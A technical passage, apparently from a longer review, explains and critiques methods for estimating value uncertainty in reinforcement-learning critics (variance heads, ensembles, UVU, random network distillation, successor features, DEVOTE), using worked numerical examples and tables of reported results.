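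The first loss may count some randomness as uncertainty about value. Suppose the critics in the coin-toss chain have an average variance of 96 at *s*₁ and a disagreement of 4. IV-RL would give the target at *s*₀ a variance of 0.81 × 100 = 81, although only 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 comes from uncertainty about the value of *s*₁. Mai and colleagues include the average variance because it also captures how the correct Q-values shift as the policy improves.

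IV-RL nevertheless learned faster than the alternatives on most tasks. After 200,000 steps with a simulated walker, its average return over 25 runs was 3,009, compared with 1,337 for an otherwise similar ensemble without the weighting and 1,423 for SUNRISE. But SUNRISE did better on a four-legged robot, with 1,462 against IV-RL's 1,281, and IV-RL had no clear advantage on a task where the main difficulty was finding any reward.

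Mai and colleagues also tested a single critic with a variance head, which is closer to what each SUM expert has. On the robot tasks, it was only slightly better than a critic without a variance head. They think a single variance estimate is too unstable, and that averaging over five critics reduces the effect of one bad estimate.

### Different ways to split the total

Other methods separate chance from missing data by comparing critics' whole return distributions instead of only their means. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributions at matching quantiles, such as the median or the 90th percentile. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to power networks, measures the distance between the distributions and uses the average variance within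 them to estimate chance.

For the critics with Q-values of 10 and 20 and variances of 1, all three methods give 25 for missing data and 1 for chance. They differ when critics agree about the average but not about the noise. Suppose two critics output normal distributions with a mean of 15, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 9:

| Method | Missing data | Chance |
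|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between means, average variance | 0 | 41 |
| Carrasco-Davis and colleagues, before adding the distance to the target | 16 | 25 |
| *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* | 16 | 41 |

The disagreement of 16 is evidence of uncertainty about how noisy the returns are. It doesn't show whether the Q-value of 15 is right, so a method for predicting errors in the Q-value should use the disagreement between the critics' means instead.

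Carrasco-Davis and colleagues also show why it matters whether a variance comes from chance. They used a simple task with five options that all had an average reward of 2, with noise whose standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 2.1. An agent that trained most on the transitions with the largest TD errors kept returning to the noisiest options, where it learned less from each sample. SUM's exploratory rule could similarly waste effort on a noisy task.

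One solution is to choose transitions in proportion to ½ log(1 + *E*/*A*), where *E* is the estimated epistemic uncertainty and *A* is the estimated noise. If *E* is 4, the priority is 0.35 when *A* is also 4, but only 0.02 when *A* is 100. On 57 Atari games, this method gave a higher median score than prioritizing by TD error with the same kind of ensemble.

### What the head can detect that an ensemble misses

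The critics in an ensemble can agree and still all be wrong. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues give the extreme case, in which all the critics start with the same weights, so their disagreement is zero however inaccurate they are. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty therefore also includes the squared distance between the ensemble's average and the TD target.

SUM's head already includes this kind of error on its training data, because it learns the mean squared error, which includes bias. SUM's simulators add little or no noise, so a high variance on a training task would mostly mean that the critic fits its targets badly or that the targets are still changing, and both are good reasons to distrust a Q-value.

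In *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) tested whether a learned variance can detect a bad fit. They trained networks on 5,000 points from a wavy curve with no noise, so any remaining error came from the networks. An ensemble of large networks fitted the curve well, and its variance was correctly high outside the range of the training data. Smaller networks couldn't fit the whole curve, and a variance trained with the same loss as SUM's revealed errors that the ensemble missed. Ensembles can miss such errors because their members may settle on similar wrong answers.

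The kind of uncertainty matters when an agent relies on an inaccurate network. Abbas and colleagues trained agents to swing up a two-part pendulum, using a learned model to simulate future steps. Models with enough hidden units could speed up learning, but very small ones severely damaged it. When the agent gave less weight to simulations where the model was uncertain, it could learn quickly even with a model that would otherwise have caused failure. The researchers suggest combining a learned variance with a method that detects missing data, since the two respond to different errors.

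## What happens to a Q-variance when the reward scheme changes?

A Q-variance is measured in squared units of reward, so its size depends on the reward scheme as well as on the critic's accuracy. This is a problem for an agent like SUM, which compares the variances of experts that may have trained on tasks with very different rewards.

### Larger and smaller rewards

If a task multiplies every reward by *c*, the correct Q-values become *c* times as large. The TD error changes from *r* + γQ′ − Q to *cr* + γ*c*Q′ − *c*Q, which is also *c* times as large. A Q-variance head learns the average squared error, so its variance becomes *c*² times as large, even though the critic's errors remain the same fraction of its Q-values.

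Suppose an expert from a high-reward task outputs Q = 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and an expert from a low-reward task outputs Q = 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances are 100 and 0.25, so an agent that picks the expert with the lowest variance would choose the second, even though its standard deviation is half of its Q-value, compared with a tenth for the first.

SUM's rule has a different problem with these numbers. Neither expert has both the higher Q-value and the lower variance, so it would mark the experts with the highest variances, which favours those from high-reward tasks. This may partly explain why the expert for the humanoid's standing-up task dominated.

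The usual remedy is to normalise the rewards by dividing them by a typical return for the task. If the typical returns are 100 and 1, both experts now output Q = 1, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, and the more accurate one has the lower variance. However, an agent has no record of typical returns for an unseen task. Limiting all rewards to the same range doesn't solve this, because tasks also differ in how often they give rewards. With a γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for 1,000 steps is worth about 100 at the start, while a single reward of 1 on the last step is worth about 0.00004.

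Another option is the relative error, σ/|Q|, which doesn't change when every reward is multiplied by the same number. But it becomes very large when Q is close to zero, and like SUM's factor of two, it is affected by adding a constant reward. If a bonus for staying upright raises the second expert's Q-value from 1 to 101, the relative error falls from 50% to 0.5%, even though the expert is no better at choosing actions.

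Comparing σ with the difference between two actions' Q-values avoids problems with reward scale and constant shifts in Q-values. If the Q-values are 1 and 3 and σ is 0.5, the difference is four standard deviations. It is still four if we multiply all the rewards by 10 or add 100 to both Q-values. The comparison works only if both Q-values are for the same reward scheme.

### Two tasks in one critic

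Suppose a robot trains equally often on two tasks that have the same states but opposite rewards. For the same action, the target is always +10 in one task and −10 in the other. If the critic's input doesn't identify the task, the critic learns a Q-value of 0 and a variance of 100, as with the coin toss.

But here the targets within each task have no noise, so the variance of 100 comes entirely from ambiguity about the task. It is aleatoric in the sense that more data from the same two tasks would not reduce it. Giving the critic a task label as an extra input would remove it, because the critic could then learn +10 for one task and −10 for the other. If the rewards in each task also had random noise with a variance of 4, the head would learn 104 without the label and 4 with it.

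The variance also depends on how much data comes from each task. If 90% of the transitions come from the first task, the Q-value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The critic is then wrong by 2 in the first task and by 18 in the second, so the head learns a variance of 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18² = 36. This is far too high for the first task, where the squared error is 4, and far too low for the second, where it is 324.

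SUM's critics take the state and action as input, so they can distinguish two tasks only if the states differ. Its experts can reduce this problem by specialising, since a head trained on one task is fitted only to that task's targets.

### A variance across 50 possible tasks

Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) deliberately used ambiguity about the task in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*. Their robots face tasks with hidden properties, such as the mass of the torso or the size of a peg, which together are called the context. The critic receives the true context during training, but at test time the robot starts with only a range of possible contexts.

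They trained a separate "Q-variance network" to measure how much this ignorance affects the Q-value. For a given state, action and range, they sampled 50 contexts and calculated the variance of the critic's Q-values across them. The network learned to predict this variance by minimising the squared error. If half of the contexts gave a Q-value of +10 and half gave −10, the variance would be about 100, as in the two-task example. It would shrink if the robot could narrow down the range.

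Unlike the variance in SUM, this variance doesn't measure the critic's errors. The variance would be zero if the critic output the same wrong Q-value for all 50 contexts. It also differs from the variance in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), the method Xie and colleagues were adapting. That method's critic outputs the mean and variance of the return, so its variance covers chance differences between runs.

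In both versions, the agent uses the variance to be cautious. It tries to maximise the average return in the worst fraction α of cases, which it estimates by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the Q-value. Xie and colleagues used their version, WCPG, as a baseline for their own method, SIRSA. SIRSA averages the lowest of the 50 Q-values directly, so it doesn't need a variance. It also narrows the range of contexts as the robot gains experience.

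The results below are worst-case returns, meaning the lowest return in 50 sampled environments, averaged over 20 new ranges and 10 training runs. For each method with an α setting, the results are from the best of four α values.

| Method | Point mass | Minitaur | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCPG, trained on the full range | 34.8 | 165.5 | 3,747 | 33.8 |
| WCPG, given a narrower range | 34.7 | 174.5 | 3,871 | 68.3 |
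| SIRSA | 37.9 | 187.8 | 4,146 | 83.4 |
| Policy given the true context | 38.6 | 172.2 | 4,246 | 78.2 |

SIRSA outperformed both versions of WCPG on all four tasks, although the differences on Minitaur, a four-legged robot, were small compared with the variation between training runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variance network, because SIRSA can also learn about the context during a run.

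More caution didn't help WCPG much. The version with the narrower range had its best worst-case return at α = 1, the least cautious setting, on three of the four tasks. The paper's formula may be part of the reason. For a normal distribution, the average of the worst quarter is 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, but the formula subtracts only 0.65 at α = 0.25. At α = 1 it subtracts 0.29, when it should subtract nothing. If the code follows this formula, changing α had much less effect than intended.

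Most of the contexts change the dynamics, so these experiments are only limited evidence about unfamiliar reward schemes. The main exception is the point-mass task, where the agent has to steer around a roundabout of unknown size and loses a point for every step spent on it.

### New rewards in familiar states

A variance head can adjust to a new reward scheme only by training on it or by receiving it as an input. Suppose a robot has learned to run forwards, and its critic outputs Q = 50 with a standard deviation of 2 for some state and action. The sign of every reward is then reversed. If the robot keeps the same policy, the correct Q-value is now −50, but the critic still outputs 50 and 2 because the state and action are the same. Its error is 50 times the standard deviation it predicts. The outputs of an ensemble of such critics would also be as close together as before.

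A universal Q-function can respond to a new reward scheme because it takes the task or policy code *z* as an input. A variance head with the same inputs could output a different variance for each code, but its output for a code absent from training would be an extrapolation, as it is for an untried action. For example, a head trained on target speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second has no training targets that would make its variance high at 10 metres per second.

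Zanger and colleagues address this with universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), which uses two networks that both receive *s*, *a* and *z*. The first, *g*, has fixed random weights. The method invents a reward for each transition:

*g*(*s*,*a*,*z*) − γ*g*(*s′*,*a′*,*z*)

With this reward, *g* is a correct value function by construction. The second network learns the values of the invented rewards from the agent's real transitions, and the squared difference between the two networks is the uncertainty. The second network can match *g* if the data cover everything the policy would do. If the data lack an action the policy would eventually take, the second network lacks the information to match *g*, and the difference also appears in the states leading up to that action.

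Zanger and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide networks, UVU's uncertainty equals the variance of an ensemble of universal Q-functions. UVU never uses the real rewards, so the ensemble's variance doesn't depend on them either, and the *c*² rule for a Q-variance head doesn't apply to it. If the rewards become 100 times as large, the errors in the Q-values may grow by the same factor while the ensemble's disagreement stays the same. Practical networks have finite width and may behave differently, but anyone who reads an ensemble's variance as the size of an error should first check it against the scale of the rewards.

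### Successor features

Successor features separate what will happen from how much it is worth. They require a reward that is a weighted sum of measurable features, *r* = φ·*w*, where φ contains the features of one step and *w* contains the weights. The features might be a robot's forward speed and the torque it uses. Instead of learning a single Q-value, the critic learns ψ(*s*,*a*), the expected discounted sum of each feature. The Q-value is then

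Q(*s*,*a*) = ψ(*s*,*a*)·*w*

Suppose ψ is 200 for speed and 50 for torque. Reward weights of 1 and −0.1 give a Q-value of 200 − 5 = 195. If the owner changes the weights to 0.1 and −1 to put more emphasis on saving energy, the Q-value becomes 20 − 50 = −30. The critic can evaluate the same policy under the new weights without retraining.

The uncertainty can be recalculated in the same way. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimates in ψ, then

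Var(Q) = *w*ᵀΣ*w*

With two features, this is *w*₁²Σ₁₁ + *w*₂²Σ₂₂ + 2*w*₁*w*₂Σ₁₂. Suppose the variances are 1 for speed and 25 for torque, and the two errors are uncorrelated. The same state and action then have these variances:

| Weight on speed | Weight on torque | Variance of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 26 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |

If the errors are correlated, the third variance could be anywhere from 16 to 36. The last row follows the *c*² rule, but the agent knows the weights and can divide out their scale. A head that outputs only one variance can't give the variances under other schemes, because a variance of 1 under the first scheme doesn't imply 25 under the second. Outputting Σ instead takes 1,275 different numbers when there are 50 features.

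The error in Q is at most the largest error in ψ times the sum of the absolute weights. If every entry in ψ is within 0.5 of the truth and the absolute weights add up to 3, the Q-value can be wrong by at most 1.5. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) uses this relation to turn one guarantee about ψ into a guarantee for every set of weights, including weights chosen after collecting the data. The guarantee covers learners that store a separate estimate for each state, not deep networks.

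### Chance or missing data in ψ

The kind of uncertainty Var(Q) measures depends on where Σ comes from, not on the formula. In *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues, 2021), Σ describes how much the feature totals vary by chance from run to run, so *w*ᵀΣ*w* is the return variance. Σ follows a Bellman equation like the one for the variance of a single return, with a matrix of products of TD errors in place of the squared TD error.

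The agents subtract a multiple of this variance from the Q-value to avoid risky actions. In one experiment, a simulated arm was trained on 4 target positions and tested on 8 new ones. Areas around some targets, mostly the new ones, randomly gave negative rewards. The cautious agent entered these areas much less often than an otherwise similar agent that ignored the variance, and it usually hovered as close to the target as it safely could. This is good evidence that the variance can be useful under a reward scheme absent from training, although it measures randomness in the outcomes, not uncertainty due to the critic's limited training.

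Gimelfarb and colleagues found the Bellman equation for Σ hard to use with deep networks because it first requires accurate estimates of ψ. For the arm, they instead learned a separate distribution for each feature and ignored the correlations. In the example with weights of 1 and 1, this method would give a variance of 26, even if the correct variance were 16 or 36.

*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) used an ensemble to measure missing data. Forward-backward models are related to successor features, but they also learn the features. A backward network *B* converts a reward scheme into a code *z*, and a forward network *F* predicts the future in a form that gives Q = *F*(*s*,*a*,*z*)·*z*. The ensemble consisted of several forward networks trained with one shared backward network. With separate backward networks, forward networks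 that made identical predictions could still have different outputs, because each pair could use a different coordinate system.

The variance of *F*·*z* across the ensemble is *w*ᵀΣ*w* with *z* as the weights. In a maze task, the total variance of the forward outputs predicted the variance of Q poorly (R² = 0.18). The table above shows why, since the total is 26 for every reward scheme while the variance of Q ranges from 1 to 100.

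The agent repeatedly picks the code with the most uncertain Q-value and collects data with the corresponding policy. All the codes have the same length, so the agent can't prefer one merely because its rewards are larger. Across 15 tasks, this method generally needed less data than choosing codes at random, though its advantage was smaller on easier tasks. But a version that used the uncertainty of *F* without projecting it onto *z* performed similarly. The projection is the right way to calculate the uncertainty of a Q-value, but these experiments don't show that it improves exploration. They also don't compare the variances with actual errors.

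### When the weights are unknown

An agent on an unseen task may not know the weights *w*. Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, treat ψ as known and *w* as uncertain, which gives

Var(Q) = ψᵀΣ*w*ψ

where Σ*w* is now the covariance matrix of the weights. The agent estimates the weights by linear regression from features to rewards. Suppose it has seen 100 rewards, all in states where the first feature was 1 and the second was 0. With a standard starting assumption (a prior variance of 1 for each weight and noise with a variance of 1), the first weight now has a variance of 1/101 and the second still has a variance of 1. An action with ψ = (10, 0) has a Q-variance of about 1, and one with ψ = (0, 10) has a Q-variance of 100.

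Janz and colleagues report that their method beat the uncertainty Bellman equation of O'Donoghue and colleagues on 43 of 49 Atari games. They acknowledge that their method may underestimate uncertainty because it treats the transition probabilities as known.

Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, apply the same idea to agents that have already learned policies for many possible rewards. Such an agent only has to find the right weights for a new task. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work finds these weights by ordinary least squares. In Rupf and colleagues' tests, this standard procedure used 50,000 states with known rewards. Their method, OpTI-BFM, starts with no known rewards. It tries policies that could be very good given what it has seen so far, and updates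 the weights after each step. On 12 tasks with three simulated robots, it matched the standard procedure within 5 episodes, or about 5,000 steps.

The uncertainty in this method depends on which features the agent has seen, but not on the rewards it received. If the reward scheme later changes, the uncertainty therefore stays low even though the weights are wrong. Rupf and colleagues tested this with a walking robot whose target speed began to change after 10,000 steps. The basic method struggled to adapt, but it followed the target more accurately when it gave less weight to old rewards, which also kept the uncertainty from shrinking too far. If it discounted them too quickly, the uncertainty didn't fall fast enough and the robot could settle on poor behaviour.

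These methods also assume that the features can express the new reward. If a task rewards jumping and no feature measures height, the regression fits the closest available weights, and its estimated uncertainty about them shrinks as data accumulates. *Successor feature representations*, which *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on, relax part of this assumption. They predict how often each combination of features will occur, so the reward can be any function of the features, not just a weighted sum. They still can't evaluate a reward for something the features leave out.

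Knowing the weights exactly doesn't remove errors in ψ. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses estimated successor features to choose which rewards to request, and its error bound includes a term for errors in those features that is the same whichever rewards the agent requests. An agent on a new task would therefore need to include both *w*ᵀΣ*w* and ψᵀΣ*w*ψ in its uncertainty.

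### When the dynamics change as well

Standard successor features can't be reused so easily when the dynamics change, because ψ depends on what happens after each action. A robot that moves onto ice will have different future speeds, even if the reward weights *w* are the same. The covariance Σ also comes from the old dynamics, so *w*ᵀΣ*w* can be low even when ψ is badly wrong.

*Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2023) describes an agent that learns models of the rewards and the dynamics and calculates successor features from them. The agent uses Kalman filters, which update an estimate and its uncertainty with each new observation. In a navigation task and a combination-lock task, it could reuse its knowledge when the rewards, the dynamics or both changed, and it needed fewer samples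 than learning from scratch.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) looks for a task code that works across a range of possible dynamics. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of weights that describes the dynamics. In a grid world with new combinations of rewards and dynamics, its agent reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a standard universal successor-feature method. When trained with varied rewards but fixed dynamics, the agent reached only 86.8%. The paper also derives a bound on how much performance can drop as the new dynamics move away from the training dynamics, but the method doesn't output a variance for individual Q-values.

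## Can value uncertainty reveal which tasks an agent will fail?

SUM's unseen tasks, including the wall, produced no clear failures for an uncertainty measure to predict. Zanger and colleagues designed their test to include such failures. Their agents received a list of tasks, rejected the ones with the most uncertain Q-values, and attempted one of the rest.

### Six colours and four doors

The test uses GoToDoor, a small grid world with a coloured door in each of its four walls. The agent's input includes its own position, the positions and colours of the doors, and a code for the target colour. The agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the target door and then reappears at a random place in the grid. An episode lasts 50 steps, and its return is the number of times the agent opens the target door.

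Zanger and colleagues recorded their training data from an agent that was deliberately made weak on some tasks. When the target door was in the south or west wall, an ordinary DQN agent chose the actions and learned to do the task well. When it was in the north or east wall, a network with fixed random weights chose the actions. New agents then learned from this dataset without trying any actions themselves.

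At the start of each test episode, the new agent had to reject four of the six possible colours, and its task was one of the remaining two. Each grid had four doors, so two of the colours had no door. The best strategy was to reject those two and the colours of the north and east doors.

The dynamics and reward scheme stayed the same between training and testing. The dataset also contained most combinations of grid and target colour, though the recorded behaviour was poor in many of them. The missing combinations probably included those where no door had the target colour, because the original agent received only achievable tasks. The test therefore mainly measures whether an agent can detect that it never had the data to learn a task properly.

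### How a random network can reveal missing data

The method tested was universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), the squared difference between the outputs of a fixed random network *g* and a second network trained by TD on rewards computed from *g*. The reward for each step is *g*'s output at that step minus γ times its output at the next step. The next action is the one the policy would take, even if that action isn't in the data.

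Suppose the data contain only action *a*, which leads from *s*₁ to *s*₂ and from *s*₂ to *s*₃. The policy would take *a* in the first two states but an untried action *b* in *s*₃. If γ is 0.9 and *g* outputs 6 for (*s*₁, *a*), 4 for (*s*₂, *a*) and 10 for (*s*₃, *b*), the invented rewards are 6 − 0.9 × 4 = 2.4 in *s*₁ and 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −5 in *s*₂.

The learner has no data for *b*, so its output there depends on its starting weights. If that output is 2, the learner's value in *s*₂ becomes −5 + 0.9 × 2 = −3.2, and its value in *s*₁ becomes 2.4 + 0.9 × (−3.2) = −0.48.

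| State and action | Random network *g* | Learner | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁, *a* | 6 | −0.48 | 42 |
| *s*₂, *a* | 4 | −3.2 | 52 |
| *s*₃, *b* (untried) | 10 | 2 | 64 |

The learner matches its TD targets exactly in *s*₁ and *s*₂, but it still differs from *g* there because both values depend on what happens after the untried action. The squared gap shrinks by a factor of γ² with each step back, as uncertainty does in the uncertainty Bellman equation.

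UVU matches an ensemble when its expected squared gap is halved, because the learner and *g* both start from random weights, which doubles the variance of the difference between them. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, a fixed dataset, a fixed policy and training in infinitely small steps on all the data at once. The agents in the experiment used finite networks, small random batches and target networks, so the proof doesn't cover them exactly.

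A practical version gives *g* and the learner many heads and averages the squared gaps. Under the same assumptions, *M* heads are as good as an ensemble of *M* + 1 critics, and the estimated variance has a typical relative error of √(2/*M*). This error is 100% for 3 critics, 38% for 15 and 24% for 35. The UVU agent used 512 heads, which would reduce it to about 6%. With an error of 100%, an agent could easily confuse a task whose true variance is 4 with one whose variance is 8.

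### Results of the rejection test

The table gives average returns on the smallest and largest grids. Each critic in the ensembles had a fixed random network added to it.

| How the agent rejected tasks | Size 5 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with a correction | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Disagreement of 3 critics | 8.69 | 4.64 |
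| Disagreement of 15 critics | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Disagreement of 35 critics | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

On the largest grid, UVU achieved nearly twice the return of random rejection. It did about as well as an ensemble of 35 critics, with overlapping 90% confidence intervals (±0.12 for UVU and ±0.16 for the ensemble). Increasing the ensemble from 3 to 15 critics brought a large improvement, and going from 15 to 35 brought a smaller one, which also fits the theory.

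This is good evidence that value uncertainty can rank tasks by how well an agent will do, but the agents may not have failed the poorly covered tasks completely. Random rejection gives every colour the same chance of becoming the task. If the colours without a door earned 0 and the south and west doors earned 6.72, the north and east doors must have earned about 3.45, because (0 + 6.72 + 3.45)/3 = 3.39. This is about half the return on the well-covered tasks. If UVU sometimes kept the wrong colours, the true difference was larger.

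The agents also had to reject exactly four colours every time, which requires only a ranking. A deployed agent would have to decide whether to reject any tasks at all, which requires a threshold and some idea of what a given variance means. Each return also comes from the best policy found during 100,000 training steps, and someone deploying an agent might not know which policy that was.

Zanger and colleagues presented UVU at ICLR in 2026. Zanger reports the same GoToDoor results in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from Delft University of Technology. The results come from one family of grid worlds, with the methods tuned on the largest grid.

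### Why novelty did worse than chance

Nikulin and colleagues used a novelty score called random network distillation (RND). It trains a network to copy the fixed random network directly, with no invented reward. In the chain example, RND would have an error of 0 in *s*₁ and *s*₂, because the data contain action *a* in both states. The squared gap of 64 would appear only at the untried action, two steps too late for an agent that must choose a task in *s*₁.

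RND is myopic in this sense, but not crude. Zanger proves that with infinitely wide networks, RND's squared error matches the variance of an ensemble trained by ordinary regression. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) is about the same relationship. The ensemble in this equivalence predicts a fixed label for each input, so its variance doesn't include uncertainty about later steps.

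The dissertation also shows how well RND can work when it only has to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Networks trained on one set of small images had to distinguish that set from other sets and from distorted versions of its own images. The scores below give the probability, in percent, that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50.

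| Training images | Dropout | 15 networks | RND | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 82.2 | 91.9 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| Digits | 90.0 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 96.8 |
| Latin letters | 83.2 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Japanese characters | 87.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 96.6 |

Dropout estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network and measuring how much its output changes. Contextual similarity distillation (CSD), Zanger's own method, trains a single network to predict the variance of an ensemble. In these tests, RND performed about as well as an ensemble of 15 networks and clearly better than dropout. The tests involve no actions, dynamics or rewards, but they suggest that RND could detect when a robot's camera shows something new.

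In GoToDoor, the start of a task the agent can't solve can look entirely familiar. The dataset contains many episodes in which the agent had to reach a north door, so the grid, the colour code and the first action aren't new. But the dataset lacks a good route to the door.

That explains why novelty isn't enough, but not why RND did worse than random rejection on all six grid sizes. A score unrelated to competence should have done about as well as random choice, so RND's scores must have tended to be lower on tasks the agent failed. Zanger and colleagues don't give a reason. The random network used for the north and east doors may often have repeated the same actions, such as turning on the spot, which would have filled the data with nearly identical transitions that soon became familiar. For the other doors, the skilled agent kept reappearing in new places, so its transitions were more varied.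 RND could then have given its lowest scores to tasks the agent had never learned.

The corrected version of RND supports the view that later steps matter. One way to include them is to treat novelty as a reward and train another Q-function to predict its discounted total. But that Q-function sees only actions in the data, so it is never trained on the novelty of untried ones. It may predict a total near 0 for action *b* in the chain, even though *b* is the least familiar.

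The correction adds the RND error directly to this Q-function's output, including when that output is used in a TD target. The RND error is half the squared gap, which is 32 for *b*. If the Q-function's own output for *b* is 0, the corrected total is 32 for *b*, 0.9 × 32 = 28.8 in *s*₂ and 25.9 in *s*₁. The correction raised the return on the largest grid from 2.25 to 5.64, although UVU still did better.

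### How a variance head might do on the same test

Zanger and colleagues didn't include a Q-variance head in the comparison, but the structure of GoToDoor suggests that a head like SUM's would output a variance near zero at the start of every well-fitted task. Moving and turning have predictable results, so the TD target for the first action has almost no spread, whatever the target colour. The agent would therefore have little to base its choice on.

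The outcome is random only when the agent opens the right door and reappears somewhere else. Suppose the next Q-value is 3 from half of the possible locations and 5 from the other half. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the targets are 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which have a variance of 0.81. The head would therefore output its highest variance when the agent succeeds.

A critic that learns the spread of whole returns, like DSAC's, could be even more misleading here. An agent that never opens a door gets a return of 0 in every episode, so its return has no variance. If it opens several, the number of doors it opens, and therefore its return, varies with where it reappears. An agent that rejected the tasks with the highest return variance would tend to reject the ones it could do.

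These predictions assume that the critic fits its targets well. If the poorly covered tasks also had large training errors, a Q-variance head could detect them, while an ensemble might miss them. Running the GoToDoor test with a Q-variance head would show whether the predictions hold in this environment, but not whether they hold under a new reward scheme.

### Uncertain tasks and hopeless tasks

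An agent can be certain that it will fail. Suppose the GoToDoor dataset had included many attempts to find doors that didn't exist. Every attempt would have earned 0, so with enough data the agent would have learned a Q-value of 0 with little uncertainty. An agent that rejects only the tasks it is most uncertain about would keep the impossible ones. UVU may have avoided this problem because the agent that collected the data received only achievable tasks.

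A better rule would combine the Q-value with its uncertainty. Take three tasks with these invented estimates:

| Task | Q-value | Standard deviation | Q-value minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well practised | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Known to be impossible | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Poorly covered | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The impossible task has the lowest standard deviation, and the Q-value alone doesn't separate the other two. In the last column, the well-practised task ranks first, followed by the poorly covered one. All the agents in the comparison except the random one rejected tasks by uncertainty alone. None used low Q-values to decide which tasks to reject, so the results don't show how much the uncertainty estimate adds to the Q-value.

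*An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning* (Wu, van der Vaart et al., 2026) derives an upper confidence bound for a value learned by TD and shows that a neural network can estimate it. An upper bound suits exploration, but an agent deciding which tasks to refuse would need a lower bound.

### How random priors disturb the Q-value

UVU keeps its random network separate from the critic. In ensembles like those in the GoToDoor test, each critic's output includes the output of a fixed random network, called a prior, which the rest of the critic learns to cancel where there are data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* identifies a problem with this approach when the critics learn from TD targets, and presents an algorithm, DEVOTE, that avoids it.

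If *f* is the trainable part of a critic and *g* is its prior, the critic's Q-value is *f* + *g*. With primes for the next step, the TD error is

*r* + γ(*f′* + *g′*) − (*f* + *g*) = (*r* + γ*g′* − *g*) + γ*f′* − *f*

The trainable part therefore learns as if its reward were *r* + γ*g′* − *g*. Suppose the real reward is 1 at each of two steps, γ is 0.9, and the prior's outputs in the three states are 5, −3 and 4. The trainable part learns from rewards of 1 − 2.7 − 5 = −6.7 and 1 + 3.6 + 3 = 7.6.

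In theory, these disturbances cancel. The prior's output of −3 reduces the first reward by 2.7 and raises the second by 3, which is 2.7 after discounting. But they cancel only if the network learns both large numbers accurately, and any error enters the next round of TD targets. The extra term γ*g′* − *g* is UVU's invented reward with the sign reversed. UVU trains a separate learner on the invented reward, which is designed to leave the real Q-value unchanged.

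DEVOTE's remedy is to divide the trainable part into three networks:

- The base network learns the ordinary Q-value from the real rewards.
- The corrector learns to output −*g*, so that it cancels the prior in states the agent has visited.
- The residual network learns how much of the prior will remain uncancelled at later steps.

The critic's Q-value is the sum of these three outputs and the prior. For example, if the prior is 8 in an unfamiliar state and the corrector outputs −1, the remainder is 7. If later steps leave no remainder, the residual network learns 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 one step earlier. Different random priors leave different remainders, and the spread of the resulting Q-values is the measure of uncertainty.

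The method gives each network its own squared error in the loss, which prevents the prior from affecting the base network's estimate of the real reward. With the usual single loss, an error of +1 in one part and −1 in another would cancel, and training would correct neither. With separate losses, the squared errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so training reduces both.

### Does the uncertainty track value errors?

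The DEVOTE researchers tested this remedy on a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright. They collected data with a partly trained policy and trained critics to estimate the policy's value. They then labelled a fixed set of states as familiar or unfamiliar according to how often the policy visited the region around each one. The dynamics and rewards were the same throughout, so the unfamiliar states were rare situations within a known task.

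The test measured whether uncertainty was higher in unfamiliar states, using the same kind of score as the image tests, and how strongly uncertainty correlated with the error in the estimated value. The separate losses did better than ordinary TD training on both measures across a range of priors. They also kept the estimated value of the starting state closer to the returns the policy earned.

The second part is especially useful because it compares uncertainty with error directly, which the SUM experiments didn't do. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee calibration. If a critic's standard deviations are 1, 2 and 3 and its errors are 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect even though the critic is overconfident by a factor of ten. Its standard deviations could still be used to rank states by risk, but not to estimate the size of an error.

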